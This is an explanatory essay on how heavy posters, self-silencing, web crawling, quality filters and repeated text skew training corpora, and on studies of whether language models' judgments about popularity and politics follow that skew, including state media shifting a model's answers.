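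The tilt doesn't always favour the same side, even on one platform. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a model that combines social media data with representative surveys to estimate who takes part in a discussion (*Defining Participation Bias in Social Media*, 2023). They estimated that Republicans and men took a larger part in the gun control debate on Twitter, although the platform's American users leaned Democratic and were evenly split between men and women. The method works only on topics for which surveys exist.

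In *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter*, Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues (2020) studied discussion of the 2019 state election in Saxony, Germany, and found that the smaller political camp was more vocal. They sorted users into camps by whom they retweeted, then looked at who replied to tweets by politicians, journalists and other prominent accounts. In the published version of the study, 48.2% of the smaller camp, whose members mostly shared far-right content, replied to such tweets, compared with 22.4% of the larger camp. The smaller camp made up about 27% of the two camps combined but 44% of those who replied, as calculated from the user counts in that version. Its members also wrote a disproportionate number of the replies. The same pattern appeared after riots in Leipzig that New Year's Eve.

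Prolific writers' opinions differ from other people's on some topics and barely differ on others, so the direction of the resulting error has to be measured each time. Differences over civility may be more consistent than differences in political opinion. Kim and Noh trained a program to detect hostile comments and ran it on a sample from Naver. It classed 61% of the comments by the least active 40% of commenters as civil, but only 40% of those by the most active 1%. Pew found in 2021 that 27% of high-volume tweeters considered the tone or civility of discussion on Twitter a major problem, compared with 42% of other users. A model trained on text from the most active users could overestimate how common rudeness is and how acceptable people find it, even if its estimates of how people vote were fairly accurate.

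Hostile users also tend to be better connected. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked surveys to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021. The expected numbers were about 420 posts and 220 followers for a user of average political hostility, and about 900 posts and 370 followers for a user 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In Pew's 2019 figures, the median heavy tweeter had 387 followers and the median of the other users was 19. Both sets of figures support Shalizi's expectation that people who post more also have more connections. They don't show whether people gain followers because they post a lot, or post a lot because they have an audience.

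### Why people hold back

In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it from speaking, a process known as the spiral of silence. A passionate minority that posts constantly has the opposite effect, making its view look more common than it is.

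In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) looked for this effect on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. Existing posts couldn't show which views people were keeping to themselves, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 propose topics that might divide members of two large subreddits, and asked active members to check that the topics were relevant. They used eleven topics, including abortion, voter ID laws and military spending.

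The researchers recruited American members of political subreddits through the survey platform Prolific and quizzed them about those communities. For each topic, participants chose the viewpoint closer to their own and said how much they thought most members of the subreddit agreed with it. They then imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet expressed that view in the comments, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to express it from their main account. After exclusions, the analysis covered 439 responses about twelve subreddits. These came from only 58 people, including 21 Democrats and 21 Republicans.

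When participants thought most members did not share their view, they said they were likely to post it in 27.9% of responses. In the other 72.1%, they would stay silent or at least were not inclined to speak. When they thought the majority agreed with them, they were likely to post in about half of the responses (the paper gives 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another). Most of the silence was therefore ordinary reluctance to post, and feeling outnumbered added 19 to 25 percentage points.

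An effect of that size could still shift the text considerably. Suppose 30% of a community hold a view, everyone knows it is a minority view, and people post at the rates they gave in the survey. If the majority's rate is 50%, the view would make up about 19% of the text. But the survey measured what respondents said they would do in an imagined situation, and Zhao and colleagues point out that respondents might act differently in a real one. The survey also can't show that feeling outnumbered caused the silence.

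Some of this silence might cancel out in a large corpus, because a person may withhold a view in one community and express it in another. Opposition to abortion, for example, was a minority view in r/politics but a majority view in r/conservative, and 54 of the 58 participants were active in more than one community. The silence would cancel out completely only if the communities on each side produced suitably balanced amounts of text, and nothing ensures that they do.

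Zhao and colleagues also compared what people posted in r/politics with what members said about themselves in private. Submissions there must link to news articles, so the researchers used published ratings of news outlets to classify nearly 30,000 links. Of those links, 74.4% were liberal, while 58.6% of the 218 members they surveyed said they were liberal. The 16-point gap is evidence that posts and members differ, but it doesn't measure self-silencing, because a conservative can link to a liberal newspaper and liberals may enjoy posting links more.

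A field experiment partly contradicts the spiral of silence. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, set up six private subreddits and invited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Of these, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and one person wrote 114. Among people who commented, those who perceived a larger gap between their own attitudes and the group's wrote more.

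Both results could be right. A group's average output per member is the share of members who post multiplied by how much those members write on average. If people who feel outnumbered are half as likely to post, but those who do write twice as much, their view will still get its proportionate share of the text, but from fewer and probably more determined people. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because its participants were mostly liberal, largely agreed with one another, and knew that researchers were watching, as the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* points out.

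Oswald and colleagues also found that people who thought the discussions were toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, people with this view tended to comment more. The researchers offered members of two of the groups $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. This made participation only modestly more even, which suggests that many quiet people had stronger reasons for silence than a lack of reward.

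### Three ways to be missing

*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 preprint by Oswald and four other researchers, describes a "production-consumption gap" in which a small minority writes most political content online, while most people read it and say little. The researchers worry that people who see only the posts will draw conclusions about everyone else. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, Iyer (2025) reports that Oswald's team thinks ordinary users and researchers who study posts may both misjudge public opinion, and that the researchers' mistakes can reach politicians and people who don't use social media.

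The preprint draws on earlier research to make an argument about human observers. Extending that argument to language models is an inference, although a model trained on posts is in a similar position to the researchers. The preprint also describes a complication, which is that people who repeatedly see a position presented as widely accepted may come to adopt it, as Iyer reports. If so, the share of people who hold the position could move towards its share of the text, making an initially wrong estimate less wrong.

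The term "silent majority" combines people who are missing from online text for different reasons. Some are offline. They are probably few in South Korea, where fast internet access is so widespread that Kim and Noh attribute unequal commenting mainly to preference. In other countries they may be numerous, and their views enter a corpus only when someone else, such as a journalist or a pollster, reports them. Others are absent only from a particular site. In 2019, 78% of American adults didn't use Twitter, but many of them could have been writing elsewhere.

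Other people read a great deal online but never post, or never post about public questions. Shortly before the 2020 election, Pew found that around 70% of American social media users never or rarely posted about political or social issues, while 9% did so often, according to an article from AEI, an American think tank. These quiet readers may be demographically similar to the people who write. In the Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues found no significant demographic differences between participants who commented and those who wrote nothing, but the silent ones had a lower opinion of the discussion. Balancing a corpus by its writers' age and sex would therefore not necessarily correct for the absence of silent people's views.

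The last group is the hardest to notice because its members do post. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, 42 of the 58 participants held at least one opinion that they thought most of a community did not share. In the town, a resident who opposes loose dogs might post every week about bread but never mention dogs, because they have decided the argument isn't worth it. Counting each of the forum's authors once would include this resident but still miss their opinion of loose dogs.

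## What crawling and filtering do to the imbalance

Online text reaches a language model only if someone collects it and a developer keeps it. Either step can change the balance of opinion in the training data. The town forum, where 71% of posts favour loose dogs, would contribute nothing if its owner blocked crawlers, but it might contribute far more than its size suggests if developers judged it to be high quality.

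Much of what outsiders know about collection concerns Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away for free. Each of its roughly monthly crawls contains more than two billion pages. Common Crawl's *About* page cites a Mozilla Foundation review of 47 language models released from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had used filtered copies of this data to train at least 64% of them. Baack (2024) points out in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own crawlers. The rules for these crawlers may differ from Common Crawl's.

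### How a crawler ranks websites

Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, far more than the three billion or so pages it aimed to fetch in a month. Since 2017 it has decided what to fetch mainly with harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all the others in the network of links. For a site v, the formula is

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

where d(u,v) is the smallest number of links one has to follow to get from site u to site v. A site from which v can't be reached adds zero. Published descriptions disagree about the direction of the links. Baack counts paths that lead to a site, while Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, describes a central site as one that can reach many others. The formula here follows Baack.

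Suppose the web consists of the town's newspaper and forum, a dog club and three blogs. All three blogs link to the newspaper, two of them also link to the dog club, and the newspaper links to the forum.

| | Incoming links | Sum | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Forum | 1 | 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ | 2.5 |
| Dog club | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Each blog | 0 | none | 0 |

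The forum has one incoming link and the dog club has two, but the forum ranks higher because its link comes from a site that everybody else links to. Harmonic centrality therefore differs from in-degree, the number of incoming links, although sites with many incoming links usually have high harmonic centrality too. It doesn't measure readership either. Common Crawl counts every kind of link, including links to web fonts and code libraries.

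The ranking affects both whether the crawler visits a site and how many pages it takes. Common Crawl ranks registered domains such as blogspot.com, which can contain many hosts, such as individual blogs. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the organisation's crawl engineer, gives the limits for 2022. A top domain could supply up to 35 million URLs, with no more than 150,000 from any one host. A domain that was new to the crawler or at the bottom of the ranking could supply up to 1,000, though few small sites have that many pages. The crawler also prioritises new URLs and pages it hasn't fetched for a while, which works against the sites it has already crawled most.

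Burns, who works at Common Crawl, argues that the advantage of central sites carries over to models because the crawler visits these sites more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and make up more of the training data. The argument is plausible, but Burns does not measure the result.

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) offers some indirect support. It models the web as a permanent core of domains that appear in every crawl and a changing remainder that appear only in some. Fitted to Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2025, the model puts about 40% of domains in the core. The paper's estimates suggest that each crawl catches roughly 78% of the other domains, which would make the core about 46% of the domains in any one crawl. That is a fairly small gain, and it does not account for how many pages each domain supplies. Paris and colleagues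 interpret the core as the well-linked part of the web, but they left a breakdown by rank to later work.

Repeat visits could add to the imbalance. The November 2025 crawl contained 2.29 billion pages, only 636 million of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). A developer who combined a year of crawls without removing duplicates could end up with a dozen copies of the same page, whereas using a single crawl, or removing duplicates across all of them, would leave one copy however central the site was.

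### Why the biggest sites can come out small

Alongside its list of the domains with the most pages, Common Crawl warns that "highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented". It says this is because its crawler follows site owners' rules and tries not to overload their servers.

The second reason is that the crawler can make only a limited number of requests to each host. Nagel says it waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, and that a crawl took 14 days. At that pace it could make at most about 242,000 requests to one host, however many pages the host had. YouTube is among the highest-ranked domains on the web, but the December 2025 crawl contained only 273,565 of its pages, compared with 479,823 from the University of Wisconsin.

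One month's count can mislead because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A site may therefore have many more pages in the archive than in the latest crawl (Common Crawl, 2026). But this crawling schedule wouldn't explain why YouTube supplies fewer pages than a university.

The site owners' rules probably matter more for public opinion. Owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should avoid, and Common Crawl obeys it. Baack reports that Facebook and other big social media platforms have long blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and that a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do so too. Nagel's slides reproduce the rules of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which let most crawlers read its articles but not its comment threads.

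Much of the best evidence on heavy writers comes from tweets and news comments, which these rules tend to exclude. If developers don't obtain that text another way, the most active tweeters may have little direct influence on a model. The blocks also remove professional journalism, including reports of opinion polls. It is hard to guess which loss matters more.

### What quality filters keep

*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that developers often discard more than 90% of what a crawler collects. They typically select languages, remove pages with certain words or formatting, and delete duplicates. They then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small program trained to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages, and keep those that score above some threshold.

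The choice of reference set can make a filter favor popular text even if no one counts links. For Pile-CC, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, the reference set consisted of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, so the filter measured quality by resemblance to what one website's active users liked.

Some classifiers also favour well-linked sites, but not all do. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran ten classifiers on three million documents from 532,628 hosts in a Common Crawl archive from early 2024. About half of the variation in scores was between hosts, so a classifier can raise or lower the weight of whole sites. Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Starting with the most central hosts, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as it did when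 picking hosts at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given the best-scoring hosts in advance collected four to eight times as many.

A host's centrality is only loosely related to its classifier scores, and part of the relationship comes from language. The classifier from DataComp-LM, a research project on training data, gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. The rank correlation between its scores and centrality, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.08 across all hosts and 0.06 among English hosts alone. All ten classifiers showed a positive correlation among English hosts, with a maximum of 0.24, so filtering probably adds a little to the weight of well-linked hosts in English text.

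An experiment by Yu and colleagues complicates this. They simulated crawls of 900 million English pages and trained small models on what each crawl collected. Models trained on a crawl that prioritized pages with many incoming links reached 69.5% of the best achievable score, compared with 78.1% for a random crawl. Differences in language can't explain the gap, since all the pages were in English. But Yu and colleagues ranked individual pages rather than hosts, and they used the DataComp-LM classifier, which had the weakest correlation with centrality among English hosts in Ostendorff's data.

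Starting with central hosts had a clearer effect on where the text came from. In Ostendorff's simulation, it cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .uk and .jp) from 422 to 223. A corpus that draws on fewer countries could misrepresent world opinion even if heavy and light writers within each country agreed.

Ostendorff also compared the fraction of each host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the fraction of the fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. Across 5.7 million hosts the correlation was −0.08. The crawler does not go deeper into sites whose pages tend to pass the filter, so the two steps don't compound each other much. That could change if crawlers adopt Ostendorff's proposal to sample about three pages from each host and then fetch more from hosts that score well. This would collect far more usable text, but Ostendorff warns that it could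 also reduce the representation of languages, regions and types of content that the classifiers score poorly. Users of the archive couldn't restore the missing pages by changing the filter, as they can today, because the crawler would never have fetched them.

These studies describe websites. *AboutMe* (2024) also describes the people who created them. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million descriptions that website creators had written of themselves, extracted the creators' interests, social roles and locations, and ran ten filters on their pages. Some quality classifiers favoured particular topics, and language filters missed English text from some parts of the world. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested the kind of filter used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban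 areas.

Word lists can have similar effects. The developers of C4, another popular version of Common Crawl, dropped pages containing any word on a list aimed mainly at pornography. Baack notes that this also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. All of these filters are several years old. They show that a writer's social position can affect whether their text survives, but the researchers didn't ask whether prolific writers fared better than occasional ones.

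### Copies and repeats

Removing duplicates reduces the weight of text that other people copy. If forty websites reprint a columnist's article, a crawler may collect forty copies, and a developer who finds them all keeps one. This reduces one effect of being well connected, but it does little about people who write a lot, because differently worded posts all survive.

Repetition has the opposite effect. Alongside crawled pages, developers usually include sources they consider especially good, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books, and they may train on them several times. These sources tend to be well linked, but their rules limit how much opinion gets in. An editor who writes thousands of neutral sentences about dog parks adds many tokens that favor neither side.

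### Training on hubs and fringes

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a developer deliberately changes the balance between central and peripheral hosts. Their method, WebGraphMix, ranks hosts mainly by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. A different measure guides Common Crawl. WebGraphMix ranked Facebook, Google and YouTube near the top, and hosts such as a dance-film company and a personal writing blog near the bottom.

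The larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on about 28 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. On 23 tasks, the model trained on a uniform random sample averaged 39.8%. An equal mix of text from the most central and the most peripheral hosts raised this to 41.4%, and adding a quality classifier raised it to 43.8%. Training on text from only central or only peripheral hosts worked less well than the mix. Text from central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning but hurt reading comprehension, while text from peripheral hosts helped with factual knowledge.

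The tasks measured the models' capabilities, not their estimates of public opinion. But the experiment does show that where text sits in the network can affect what a model learns from it, even when the amount of text is held constant. The mix of writers could also change for unrelated reasons. A developer who adopted the equal mix to gain a point or two on benchmarks would give more weight to huge platforms and obscure personal sites and less to everything in between, and might never check how this affected the balance of opinion.

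Badoni and colleagues also found that central hosts each supplied somewhat more documents and tokens than peripheral ones in their starting corpus, which other researchers had already filtered and deduplicated. But central hosts presumably have more pages on the live web too, so this doesn't show whether their share of the text rose or fell between the web and the corpus.

### From hosts to authors

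For a single author, the steps combine into a product:

$$W = n \times c \times s \times m$$

Here n is the number of texts the author writes, c is the chance that a crawler fetches a given text, s is the chance that a fetched text survives the filters, and m is the number of times the developer repeats it in training. W is the author's expected final weight, assuming texts of equal length. Someone who writes in several places has a separate product for each, and their weight is the sum. With some invented numbers:

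| | Texts | Chance of being fetched | Chance of surviving | Repetitions | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum regular | 200 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Newspaper columnist | 40 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 20 |
| Commenter on a blocked site | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

The forum regular writes five times as much as the columnist but ends up with a tenth of the columnist's weight in the training data. The commenter writes more than the two combined and ends up with no weight. Most studies of heavy writers count posts on the live web, which would rank these three in the reverse order of their weight.

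The same multiplication applies to the two sides of an argument. The forum has 2.5 posts in favour of loose dogs for each one against. If crawling and filtering keep 1% of the posts on each side, the text share in favour is still about 71%. If supporters' posts are twice as likely to survive, perhaps because they are longer and better punctuated, the odds double and the text share rises to 83%. If opponents' posts are ten times as likely to survive, it falls to 20%, which happens to be the true level of support. As with output, the balance changes only if a text's chance of getting through depends on the view it expresses.

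Applying the formula to real people requires c and s for each author, but the research gives them, at best, for hosts. A single central host can carry the writing of millions of people, most of whom have few connections themselves. Blogspot.com was the largest domain in the December 2025 crawl, with 19.4 million pages on 243,824 hosts, or about 79 pages per host. Hugging Face notes in its guide to a later crawl that Blogspot.com tops lists of the largest domains because they add up every blog on Google's Blogger service.

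Common Crawl's budgets can give an obscure writer a better chance of being included than a prominent one. A Blogger user with six readers benefits from the budget of blogspot.com, which ranked 24th among web domains in 2021, while a much better-known writer whose own domain has few incoming links may get only the 1,000-address minimum. Popularity might still matter within a platform, since Nagel says the crawler partly uses incoming links to turn a domain's score into scores for its pages. Nagel counted about 5.2 million known blogspot.com subdomains in 2021, around twenty times as many as the December 2025 crawl included. It is not known whether the included subdomains belonged to better-connected or more prolific bloggers.

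So the pipeline's net effect on authors is also unknown, including its direction. None of these studies recorded individual authors' output, connections and opinions and then checked how much of their text reached a training set. Such a study looks feasible for people who write on the open web. Researchers could survey a random sample of adults, as Pew did for Twitter, ask permission to follow everything they publish, and look up the pages in Common Crawl's public index and in a corpus released by a developer. The sample would have to be large, because most participants would have written very little.

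## How text frequency becomes a model's sense of what is common

If a training corpus included all 2,800 posts from the town forum, a model would be trained to predict 2,000 arguments for loose dogs and 800 against. We can work out exactly what the model would learn from a simplified version of the forum.

### What training rewards

Imagine that every post contains the words "In the park, dogs should be", followed by either "loose" or "leashed". The model gives "loose" a probability q and "leashed" the remaining 1 − q. For each post, training adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Over the whole forum, the penalty is

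$$L(q) = -2000 \ln q - 800 \ln(1-q)$$

A higher q reduces the penalty on the 2,000 posts that say "loose" and increases it on the other 800. The total penalty is lowest when 2000/q equals 800/(1 − q), which gives a q of 2000/2800, or 71%, the same as the text share. If the model gave "loose" its population share of 20% instead, the average penalty per post would rise from 0.60 to 1.21, and further training would raise q again.

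The formula includes neither the population share nor the number of authors, so 36 posts by one resident count the same as one post each by 36 residents. In the earlier group of 1,000 people, the best prediction is therefore 60%, the view's share of the texts, even though only 25% of the people held it.

Real posts start in different ways, and a model predicts each word from all the text before it. One person's 36 posts also resemble one another more than 36 people's posts do, so a model might learn to distinguish types of writer. In the group of 1,000, the view appears in 70% of the heavy writers' texts and 20% of the light writers' texts. If heavy writers had a distinctive style, the model could learn both figures and use whichever suited the passage. But to estimate the share of people who hold the view, it would also need to have learned that heavy writers are only a tenth of the group.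 Weighting the two figures by people gives 25%, while weighting them by texts gives 60% again.

### Statements and surveys

The formula describes what a forum user is likely to write next. What residents think is a different question, and when someone asks a chatbot about it, other text in the corpus may be more directly relevant.

Suppose the council surveyed the town, and the newspaper reported that 20% of residents want dogs off the leash. To predict the number in that sentence, the model has to learn "20%", and the forum posts help little because hardly any of them contain a sentence like it. The model can then estimate public opinion from either the frequency of statements on each side or the published figure. It might continue a forum thread in favour of loose dogs seven times out of ten and still answer 20% when a user asks for the percentage. The two sources aren't entirely separate,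 since a supporter may also post that "most people here want this", and the model learns from that claim too.

Researchers who test models on survey questions must account for the chance that the results were in the training data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses 961 older questions from seven large survey programmes, whose results were public before developers trained the models. It adds 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted in October and early November 2026, after all sixteen models had finished training, so no model could have memorised the answers to them.

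If published polls correct a model's picture of the public, the distortion should be largest on topics without them. The corpus studies below don't test this prediction. If no one has surveyed a town about dogs, a model might still draw on a national survey of dog owners. Models' estimates would be most distorted on topics without even a related survey, such as disputes in small places, new controversies, and everyday manners that pollsters rarely ask about.

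Even if everyone wrote the same amount, text could still misrepresent everyday behaviour, because people seldom write about what they take for granted. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which is constant but rarely worth mentioning. Researchers call the gap between how often something happens and how often text mentions it reporting bias. A resident who walks a leashed dog every day has nothing to post, while a loose dog that knocks over a child may start a thread of 200 replies. A model that learned the descriptive norm from the forum alone could overestimate how often dogs run loose, whatever the balance of opinion there.

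A model may also fail to use a survey that was in its training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the OLMo 2 models recognised facts such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona". The models did better when the sentence began with the name that was common in their training data than when an equivalent sentence began with the rare one. The order made no significant difference when both names were common. By analogy, a model might recognise the result of a survey about dogs but miss it when the question starts with the name of a little-known town.

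Models that search the web offer some evidence of what happens when good sources are missing. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that monitors disinformation, examined questions on topics with little or no mainstream news coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the 128 answers counted for each model. But models don't always repeat what prolific sources say. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

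The two results may differ because fact-checkers and journalists had already written about more of the claims in the second test. Both concern facts rather than public opinion, and a page that a model retrieves during a search differs from one in its training data. Still, the results fit the idea that a small amount of reliable text, where it exists, can outweigh a lot of repetition.

### How popular the models think things are

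Few developers publish their training data, so most studies that compare a model's training data with its behaviour use open models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They then asked the models to score each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, in a separate test, to choose the more popular of two. The second test was repeated across many pairs, and the researchers turned the choices into a ranking.

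The larger model's ranking correlated at 0.795 with the ranking by number of mentions, and its scores correlated at 0.753. For the smaller model, the correlations were 0.737 and 0.614. This is some of the best evidence that frequency in a corpus carries over into a model's judgments about the world. In most other studies, researchers ask models for their own positions.

The design makes high correlations easier to obtain, though, because it is easy to tell a world-famous person from an obscure one. For each of the five categories, the researchers drew 5,000 names at random and kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. The larger model's correlation fell to 0.509 among the most-mentioned names alone and to 0.308 among the least-mentioned.

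Real popularity could also explain much of the pattern, because people write more about popular things. Wikipedia page views correlated with the number of mentions at 0.755. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow mentions more closely than page views. But their main comparison measures how well page views and the models' judgments each match mentions, without comparing the judgments with page views directly.

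A high correlation between a model's estimates of people's fame and how often they are mentioned isn't necessarily an error, because being famous is largely a matter of being talked about. But an opinion can be widespread without anyone talking about it.

### Political opinions in corpora and models

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with five corpora and with the American public, using a survey about 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. In one case, 53.6% agreed with the court that states could not prohibit religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic.

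The researchers asked each model each question 30 times and recorded how often its answer agreed with the court's decision. To find the positions expressed in the corpora, they searched for documents containing keywords related to each case. The search for a case on lethal injection found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models. Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models tested, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the researchers converted the average rating into a probability.

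Across the 32 cases, two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models did not correlate significantly with the survey answers. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo matched three of the corpora significantly more closely than they matched the human groups.

Other models fit the pattern less well. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a public approximation of its training data and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public's answers. OLMo was the only model family that the researchers knew had trained on the exact corpus they examined. GPT-4o matched corpora whose relation to its training data is unknown, which suggests that large web corpora have similar leanings.

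Even a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so it would still be perfect if OLMo's answers sided with the court 20 percentage points more often than the documents in every case. The study therefore shows that support for the court in OLMo's answers tends to rise and fall with support in its training documents, but not that the two levels match.

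Llama's stance labels are another source of uncertainty. On a sample of 80 documents, its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings. If its errors were skewed in the same direction as other models' answers, those models would appear to match the corpora more closely than they do.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose three model families with largely separate training data and randomly sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, instead of searching for keywords. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they weren't political.

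The researchers then compared stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, the environment and social welfare. For each issue, a language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing the policy. The models under study responded to 239 statements from European voting guides. Each statement had 72 versions, with 30 answers per version.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
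|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Sample conversations | OLMo 3, after the first post-training stage | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | OLMo 3, after the next stage | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the average correlation was 0.88. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A cruder count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also showed a left-leaning skew in the three pretraining datasets where Ceron and colleagues could do it.

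The correlation of 0.88 is less informative than it looks. It compares only eight issues, and for Falcon the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's answers might match Dolma, which it wasn't trained on, about as well as they match its own training data. These correlations are high partly because of how the researchers defined the issues. Some are policies the left tends to support and others are policies it tends to oppose, so any two left-leaning sources will agree on most of the signs.

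The datasets and models appear to share more than a general lean. Law and order was the issue on which most of the datasets came closest to an even split, and also the one on which most of the models had the weakest stance. Ceron and colleagues caution that none of this shows that changing the data would change the models.

The ratios don't show how far the text departs from the population either, because the study doesn't compare them with a survey. They also count documents instead of authors. A ratio of 1.77 could mean that 1.77 times as many people wrote from the left, or that equal numbers wrote from each side but those on the left wrote 1.77 times as much. Only the second would be a distortion caused by prolific authors.

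Neither study tested models' estimates of what share of the public holds a view. The results support the claim that a model's own positions resemble those in its training text, but they don't show whether the model treats that text as representative of the public.

### A government as a prolific author

Research on Chinese state media comes closer than correlations can to showing what would happen if a few authors added a lot of text to a corpus. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers across the country print, and an app called Xuexi Qiangguo distributes approved articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from the app. They looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from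 Common Crawl.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall average.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the official wording had spread elsewhere on the web, so anyone who grouped the documents by website would attribute much of it to other authors. Removing identical documents wouldn't fully solve this, because a page can contain an official paragraph within otherwise original text.

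The researchers next further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates and random Chinese web pages both had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

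Unlike the corpus comparisons, this experiment provides causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and the answers changed. The size of the effect may differ in other models. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand documents could make a large difference, and nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how closely this procedure resembles theirs.

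For those models, Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and nine people compared the answers, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the analysis with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

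Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results, including the cross-country pattern, could have explanations besides state media. They measured how favourable the answers were, and did not ask the models how many Chinese people support the government. Their study shows that an institution can shift a model's answers by producing a great deal of text, but not whether the models overestimate the government's popularity.

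Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They therefore expect consistent wording to matter in addition to how often a view appears.

### When frequency isn't enough

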